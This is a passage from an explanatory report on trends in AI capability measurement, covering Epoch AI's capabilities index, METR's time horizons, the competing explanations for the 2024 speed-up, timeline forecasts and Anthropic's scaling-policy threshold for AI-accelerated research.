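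Even after 2023, the early frontier consists of very few models. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Growth at the frontier and its conversion into hours

Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) by fitting a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. A year's growth is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

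The rate does not depend on any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks, and got rates from 0.43 to 0.64, with a median of 0.54. But leaving out benchmarks at random cannot reveal a bias that most of them share, such as the suspected lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

Epoch also checked whether developers had inflated the scale by training for well-known tests. It compared benchmarks that at least one leading developer had publicly reported with benchmarks that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, so the difference is not statistically significant.

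To give the units a meaning, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested and used the rest to check it:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

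The next table applies the formula to the published capabilities and compares the results with METR's measurements.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

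No estimate is off by more than about a third, but the errors affect the trend. By the formula, GPT-5's horizon is 48 times GPT-4's, compared with 26 times in METR's measurements. Part of the gap may exist because Ho and colleagues used scores from higher reasoning settings than METR did for the last three models.

Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The ends of the confidence interval give doubling times of 3.4 and 5.0 months.

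Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 40-hour weeks. The forecast applies the formula to horizons several hundred times longer than those it was fitted to, so the exact number of weeks matters little.

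### Savings in training computation

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how fast training methods improve, the question that ImageNet and perplexity studies had answered with halving times of 8 to 16 months. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the gain from extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / k) times less computation.

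It is hard to separate k from b because newer models usually have both more computation and better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share methods and data but differ in size.

| Family | k | Δb per year | Saving per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
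| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

With the average k of 0.168, Δb is 0.297 and the saving is about sixfold a year, a halving time of 4.6 months. The estimates range from no saving to 50-fold, mainly because k is uncertain. Each family supplies only four models, and a small error in k causes a large error in the saving because k is a divisor in the exponent. A low k also raises Δb, because methods then account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but saw no strong reason to exclude them.

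Other choices moved the central estimate in both directions. Estimating k from all models with known training computation gave a saving of 2.7 times a year, which is probably too low because it counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from computation. A regression on computation and release date gave 20 times a year.

Sixfold a year is faster than the roughly 2.7-fold a year from the perplexity data. One likely reason is that post-training raises scores on the index's benchmarks, while perplexity mostly fails to capture its effects. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with computation. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

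### The bend in April 2024

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. They had decided to count an acceleration only if the ratio reached 2, so the result fell just short. With the data from before 2023 included, the ratio was about 1.7 and the breakpoint was in mid-2024.

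Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of them frontier models. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend and chose 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. Epoch AI repeated the fit on random resamples of the data to get 90% intervals.

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
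| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The faster pace after the break is better established than the date of the break. The interval for that date covers 17 months, starting with the release of GPT-4.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using a criterion (AIC) that penalises extra parameters. AIC favoured the two lines by a ratio of 13.5 to 1. The standard correction for small samples reduces that to about 4 to 1, because the two-line fit has four parameters and only 17 data points. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, which might fit just as well.

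In September 2026, Epoch AI split the record-setting models by type instead of by date and fitted a line to each group. The line rose 6 points a year for the ten models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 14 points a year for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

The two lines did not have to meet, so this version could also show a jump. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. An analysis that forces the lines to meet turns part of any such jump into a steeper slope. In Epoch AI's data, the slope was still steeper after the jump.

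The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4's score. In the September 2026 scores, the frontier gained only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then 11.1 points in the next year, to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The average rate from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 8.6 points a year if GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that interval and 3.9 if it were at the top.

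Since late 2024 the index has risen in nearly a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page on the statistician who leads the index. The line fitted to models up to June gives 165.8 for that date, so the index shows no second acceleration by then.

### False alarms in invented data

Ho and colleagues hoped the scale could give early warning if AI systems began to speed up AI research. To test this, they simulated data with a known pace of progress. In a typical run, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and added noise. In some runs progress suddenly became at least twice as fast, and in others its pace stayed the same.

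With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

But the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. In a plain-language article, Epoch AI said that the method reliably detects a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but did not mention the false alarms. Ho and colleagues advise using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

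Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in pace, and the method never misses a real doubling. If the false-alarm rate is 38%, an alarm raises that probability to 40%. The probability would rise to 64% at the lowest false-alarm rate in the tests and to 32% at the highest.

Real data are probably harder to judge than the simulated data. Ho and colleagues generated the scores with the same logistic curve that they later fitted, so their test could not reveal errors caused by fitting the wrong curve. They also assigned benchmarks at random, whereas in reality developers and testers choose them. The 38% figure does not apply directly to Epoch AI's estimate for April 2024, which relies on a different statistical test, but it shows that a bend in a short series of record scores is weak evidence by itself.

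### Weights and mixed testing conditions

Item response theory normally uses the answer to each question. Ho and colleagues instead used each benchmark's average score, because results for single questions are often unavailable and they wanted to include as many kinds of test as possible. The drawback is that every benchmark counts separately, however many questions it has. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the answers stayed the same.

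Suppose a model's score on a programming test implies an ECI of 145 and its score on a mathematics test implies 155. If the two tests have equal weight, the model gets about 150. Splitting the mathematics test into two benchmarks raises that to nearly 152, an increase equal to about six weeks of progress at the recent pace. The effect on the trend would be larger if test makers kept adding benchmarks for the skills that new models are best at.

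Testing conditions also vary between scores. Epoch AI runs a few of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, under consistent conditions. Most of the other scores come from outside sources, which often use different scaffolds for different models. If a model had several scores on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favours models that people have tested many times.

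Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the organization limits this bias by adding its own tests and scores from independent leaderboards. This helps least with the older benchmarks, whose scores Epoch AI took from developers' reports. If those reports overstate the early models' performance, the trend across the whole period is too flat.

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks have less influence. It still uses one average score per benchmark, and splitting a benchmark would still increase its weight.

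### More than one kind of ability

A single number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. In an earlier analysis, which Ho and colleagues discuss, Epoch AI looked for the patterns that explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The main pattern was general capability. The second was high scores in programming with low scores in vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because it is typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

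Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. That three-point gap equals about ten weeks of progress at the general index's pace.

The mix of tests matters even more when the comparison includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern, so no single scale can fit both.

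A version of the index built outside Epoch AI in August 2026 rates every test-taker on four scales and includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. The scales broadly cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one scale. The best models had passed every human level on scientific knowledge, and had probably passed the average person but not the experts on abstract puzzles.

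The extra scales require assumptions that the one-number index doesn't need. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the fit at first produced different sets of scales. The runs agreed on the four scales only after the builders required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and made the fit favour improvement from one release in a model family to the next, with larger gains over longer gaps. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human levels differently, which moved some forecasts by months or years.

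The assumption about model families is a problem for anyone studying trends, because it biases the index towards steady improvement wherever scores are missing. The index therefore cannot provide independent evidence that improvement was steady.

### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that any current measure of AI capability has this property.

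Lewis compares the index's use of the logistic curve to IQ scores, whose spacing is also a convention. Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another standard curve would change only details. The more serious weakness is that the index assumes all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

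The next table shows what that would mean for the 2024 bend. The first row starts with an invented frontier score of 110 in April 2022 and applies Epoch AI's two rates. The other rows rescale the same three scores without changing their order.

| Scale | April 2022 | April 2024 | April 2026 | Gain, 2022 to 2024 | Gain, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 110 | 126.6 | 157.6 | 16.6 | 31.0 |
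| ln(ECI − 91) | 2.94 | 3.57 | 4.20 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ln(ECI − 100) | 2.30 | 3.28 | 4.05 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Progress speeds up on the first scale, stays steady on the second and slows down on the third.

Epoch's index rises in step with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which are measured in units of time. Because the two match only on a logarithmic scale, this is stronger evidence for the order of the models and the overall pattern of growth than for the size of each step.

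A better defence is to state what a point means on a particular test. On the logistic curve, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success (its score divided by its failure rate) by a fixed factor. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so growth of 8.3 points a year multiplies the odds by about 6 each year, and growth of 15.5 points a year multiplies them by about 26. On WeirdML the factors are about 1.9 and 3.5. "Nearly twice as fast" then means that the logarithm of the odds rises nearly twice as fast on any one test.

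That meaning holds only for tests that follow the curve. It is hard to check across the 2024 bend because, at the recent pace, scores on a test as steep as ARC-AGI rise from 20% to 80% in less than a year. Comparing the years before and after the bend therefore still relies mostly on links between different tests.

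## Did progress speed up in 2024?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Growth in the two best-known measures of AI capability sped up around that time. Epoch AI's index began to rise nearly twice as fast, and METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019, began to double about every four months.

Forecasters explain this change in four ways, and each explanation implies a different future.

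| Explanation | What happened around 2024 | Doubling time to expect later |
|---|---|---|
| A faster exponential | Developers found a way of improving models that keeps working | About 4 months or less |
| A temporary gain | Reinforcement learning grew from a tiny share of training computation to a large one | Back to about 7 months |
| S-shaped curves | Reasoning training took over just as base models were levelling off | Longer and longer, unless a new breakthrough arrives |
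| A measurement artefact | Models moved on to tasks where scores or horizons rise more easily | Unknown, because it depends on the next tasks |

### When the pace changed

The dates of the speedup don't quite match the arrival of reasoning training, its most obvious explanation. Epoch AI's index starts rising faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, and the 90% interval for that break ends in August. Epoch AI dates the break in METR's time horizons to October, a month after the release.

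Part of the puzzle may come from Epoch AI's fit, which forces its two straight lines to meet and so turns a sudden jump in scores into an earlier bend. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Those lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and, extended backwards, cross about seven months earlier, in February. The original fit could therefore put the break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

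GPT-4's long lead on the index may also have distorted the date of the apparent speed-up, because the frontier barely moved until other developers caught up in spring 2024. The line would have turned upwards then even without reasoning models. GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, set records on METR's chart in May and June 2024.

METR's data don't clearly show when progress sped up, since its estimated doubling time for 2024 models alone changed from 104 to 143 days between versions of the paper. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August, compared with about 210 days historically. By these estimates, most of the speed-up came in 2025.

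### A faster exponential

The case for a lasting change in rate has strengthened since 2024 because the fast pace has continued. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at 3.6 months.

A rough check using only three models suggests that progress was faster after GPT-4o. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 2.4 seconds, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, had one of 9 minutes, so the horizon doubled about every 8.1 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which topped Epoch AI's index in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person roughly 40 hours. From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon therefore doubled about every 3.5 months.

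This explanation gives no reason to expect the new rate to last. The seven-month doubling time held for five years, through larger models, chat tuning and the first agents. The faster trend has lasted about two years, and METR changed its tasks twice in that time.

### A temporary gain from reinforcement learning

One reason to think the speedup is temporary is that reinforcement learning started from a very low base. Suppose it uses 1% of a model's training computation, and developers increase the computation used for it 20-fold a year while total training computation grows fourfold. Its share rises fivefold a year, from 1% to 5% to 25%. The share can't rise fivefold again, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computation.

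Before 2024, horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year, close to the growth in the computation used for leading training runs. If horizons follow computation again once reinforcement learning has no room left to grow, the doubling time should return to about seven months, but the gain would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons would be about 11 times longer than on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

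Progress in 2025 seemed to fit this account. Between OpenAI's o3 in April and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the best horizon rose only from about 110 minutes to 162 minutes. In August, ryan_greenblatt noted that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without a very large jump in ability. Horizons might have reached eight hours by then if scaling had produced gains quickly, but GPT-5 reached 137 minutes.

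The lull ended within days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. If horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months at that point, the longest in September 2026 would have been about 13 hours, a third of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra.

That gap is evidence against a return to the old pace by 2026, but not conclusive evidence. The times people need to complete METR's longest tasks are mostly estimates, and if those estimates are three times too long, the gap disappears. The slowdown may also come later than its proponents expected, or a new source of progress, such as AI systems helping with AI research, may have offset it before it became visible.

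### S-shaped curves

A more pessimistic account holds that every new technology improves quickly, then slowly, and finally levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, applies this idea to METR's data with one S-shaped curve for base models and another for reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date and σ is the logistic function. The term r(d) applies only to models that have reasoning training and use it. The paper multiplies the two curves because reasoning depends on a strong base model.

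The paper compared several curves using 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table gives each curve's mean squared error and its square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning S-curves, multiplied | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines), multiplied | 512 | 23 minutes |
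| Two exponentials, combined in the same way | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors favour the S-curves for a reason unrelated to the shape of progress. They are measured in minutes, so they depend almost entirely on the newest models. A twofold error in GPT-2's horizon adds only a couple of seconds. METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so it gives a twofold error the same weight at any length. The single S-curve does best partly because its parameters were fitted to minimise the same error the table reports. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and that its model has more parameters than METR's.

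An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point and slows after it. The single S-curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2025. In the two-part model, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version of the model, a plain product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve flattens. Its growth rate can never rise, because the logarithm of an S-curve only bends downwards. The fitted model's growth rate can rise because its formula includes a "1 +", so reasoning contributes almost nothing until it becomes good enough to matter. The theorem therefore supports the predicted plateau but does not explain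 the faster growth before it.

Models released since the data were collected have overtaken both forecasts. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which the single curve reached in June 2025. Its height then can't have been much higher than GPT-5's 137 minutes in August, so its ceiling is at most about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that in November 2025, although its 95% interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes. METR had published that result in December, but the paper's list of frontier models stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at the end of the 2025 lull. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, begins at 5.3 hours, which is above the ceiling.

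The two-part forecast held up a little longer. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, it would have been about six hours at the reasoning curve's inflection in June 2026. If the base curve had nearly flattened by then, the horizon could roughly double again, to a ceiling of about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is more than three times that ceiling.

METR had already explained such failures in its reasons for not fitting a logistic trend. The left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The paper did not claim to know when progress would stop, and the failed dates do not refute its broader point that the exponential depends on new breakthroughs. Its defenders could add a third curve for whatever drove progress in 2026, but a forecast made that way is hard to test unless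 it names the next technology in advance.

### Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes

The artefact explanation concerns METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) dropped that assumption in its analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaced the straight line relating the logarithm of human time to AI difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks never be easier on average.

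The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that METR's contractors spent a large share of their time on short tasks reading instructions, which makes a task longer for a person without making it harder for a model.

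The analysis tested the spline by fitting it to some task families and predicting the results on the others. The spline did better than METR's straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from six AI systems from the GPT-4 era, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate falls outside METR's 95% interval.

Frontier models crossed this range at a time that makes any change of pace hard to date. GPT-3.5 was below the range, with a horizon of 36 seconds. GPT-4 entered it in March 2023 with a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1 left it in December 2024 with 39 minutes. The record-setting models in between, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were inside the range or near its upper edge.

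A hypothetical example shows how the flat stretch can affect a trend. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except that the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes add only one unit in total. Suppose also that models gain two units of ability every year.

| Year | Ability gained so far | 50% time horizon | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 seconds | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 minutes | 4-fold |
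| 2 | 4 | 64 minutes | 32-fold |
| 3 | 6 | 4.3 hours | 4-fold |

Ability rises steadily, but the horizon grows much faster in the second year and then returns to its earlier pace, as it would if developers had found a temporary boost.

METR's published chart mostly avoids this distortion because METR fits a straight line to each model's results on tasks of every length, which limits the effect of the flat stretch. The spline analysis also estimated each system's ability directly and rescaled the results to match METR's chart. These matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), much better than the analysis's own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be good estimates of ability even if they are poor estimates of horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. A speed-up on METR's chart would then also be a speed-up in ability, at least from GPT-4 onwards, where the Time Horizon 1.1 data begin.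 The analysis does not dispute the exponential growth.

The rough check with GPT-2, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra is another way to estimate how much the flat stretch could matter. GPT-4o's horizon is the uncertain one, so the table shows the check with it at each end of the range.

| Horizon assumed for GPT-4o | Doubling time, GPT-2 to GPT-4o | Doubling time, GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 11.2 months | 2.7 months |
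| 9 minutes (METR's estimate) | 8.1 months | 3.5 months |
| 30 minutes | 6.6 months | 4.4 months |

Even the least favourable value leaves a speed-up of about half. Most of that speed-up would disappear only if GPT-6 Astra's horizon were also three times too long, which would raise the last figure to 5.9 months. In any case, the flat stretch cannot explain the fast growth of 2025 and 2026, because the frontier had moved past it by then.

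### A fault the two series may share

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both show a speed-up, but they could share a flaw, even though one uses benchmark scores and the other uses how long tasks take humans. In both, the tests given to later models spread their results further apart, which could exaggerate the speed-up.

Epoch AI added many new benchmarks to its index from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning training improves. Their estimated slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Epoch AI's method corrects for this, but how well it does so depends on how well the logistic curve fits the benchmarks. If the correction failed completely, steady progress would look 1.5 times as fast on the new benchmarks, and removing that effect would reduce Epoch AI's measured speed-up from 1.85 times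 to about 1.2.

METR's suite similarly joins one-step SWAA tasks to many-step HCAST tasks. A model that raises its success rate on single steps from 95% to 99% gains 4 points on a one-step task. On a 20-step task, its success rate rises from 36% to 82% if every step must succeed. Steady improvement on single steps would then look like a sudden acceleration once the long tasks began to affect the results.

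If both series accelerate because testers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, their agreement adds little evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI's checks on other data do not rule out this explanation. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in a mathematics-only version of the index but none in WeirdML, whose slope is much gentler than that of many newer benchmarks.

The timing in METR's data does not fit this argument well. GPT-3.5 had already nearly exhausted SWAA in March 2022, and GPT-4 was well into HCAST in 2023, so a bend caused by the join should appear in 2022 or 2023, not in late 2024. The argument also does not easily explain why horizons have kept doubling about every four months in the years since, when frontier models have been working almost entirely on multi-step tasks. It gives more reason to doubt the exact size of the speed-up Epoch AI reported than to think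 nothing changed.

### Four trajectories that fit equally well

Better statistics on the existing data would probably not settle the question. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimated task difficulties, model abilities and the trend in ability together, and tried four shapes for the trend. If ability follows a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, and if it follows a quadratic, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

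The four shapes fitted the data about equally well. They differed by at most about six points on a standard estimate of how well a model predicts results that were not used to fit it, but their forecasts differed by years.

| Shape of the trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
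| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The analysis seems to count all 730 or so hours in a month instead of METR's 167 working hours. If the time horizon doubled every 4.3 months from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, it would reach 167 hours by autumn 2027, a year before the date in the table.

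The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The estimated date barely moved from the one set by the starting assumptions, so the data contained little or no information about it. However, the power-law fit gave no support to growth slower than exponential.

The analysis doesn't directly test for a change in 2024, because none of the four shapes has a breakpoint. The main version uses only Time Horizon 1.1, which begins too late to show the older trend well. When the analysis added METR's earlier results, the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a kink that a single smooth curve didn't fit well. METR staff replied with a guess that the straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit best over the full period since 2019.

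Data from later models slightly support the faster curves. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 730 hours around December 2027. That date is inside the intervals for the quadratic and the power law, and about three months before the interval for the straight line begins. If that horizon is a threefold overestimate, the date would move to mid-2028, which is inside all three intervals.

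### What the choice does to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much the choice of slope matters within a single year. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected, but was not sure, that the recent pace was faster, and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

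The next table extends Claude Opus 4.5's five hours from its release in November 2025 to the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 18 hours |
| 5.8 months (implied by Cotra's median) | 24 hours |
| 4.3 months (METR's estimate for Time Horizon 1.1) | 42 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate of November 2026) | 63 hours |

Cotra's median lies much closer to the long-run trend than to the recent one. Five weeks after the forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the number literally because its interval was so wide, but the results on individual tasks were more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

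In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That requires a doubling time of about 3.5 months from February, almost exactly the rate METR reported in November. By September, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of one work week had reached Cotra's original 80th percentile.

The choice of curve matters even more over longer periods. The reanalysis includes a 125-year horizon, which its author connects with a forecast of AI that can take over coding, made by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A straight line and a quadratic fit the past equally well, but the dates they give for this milestone are two and a half years apart.

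The group's forecasts also vary with the method. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Its biggest new piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

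| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point of Epoch AI's index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
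| Exponential trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than a year apart. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors, which the simple trends leave out. Its date moved later when Lifland and colleagues added the condition that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

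The model had not predicted the speed-up it was now fitted to. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a less than 4% probability that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

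## Anthropic's internal index and the claim of doubled pace in 2026

The slope of a capability series helps determine what Anthropic has to do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold that the company can cross if AI progress runs twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much to AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about that pace for a year.

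### The threshold

The threshold concerns AI systems that automate research. Anthropic would cross it if models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or through "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions.

The first condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".

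The second condition is that the automation of research, rather than more staff or more computation, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the same trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means one year brings as much progress as two did before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples training computation and triples the efficiency of the methods, for a 9-fold gain in effective computation. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic says doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

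Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision specified that steady overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that whatever was slowing progress might continue to offset AI's contribution. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

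Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an earlier version of the policy committed the company to stop training a model past a threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe, and the new version allows more flexible responses. Anthropic now plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its critical development work and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It must also get a full outside review of any risk report that covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

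### From "not yet" to "imminently"

During 2026, Anthropic's statements came closer to saying that the threshold had been met. Its February risk report rated the danger from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and because the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

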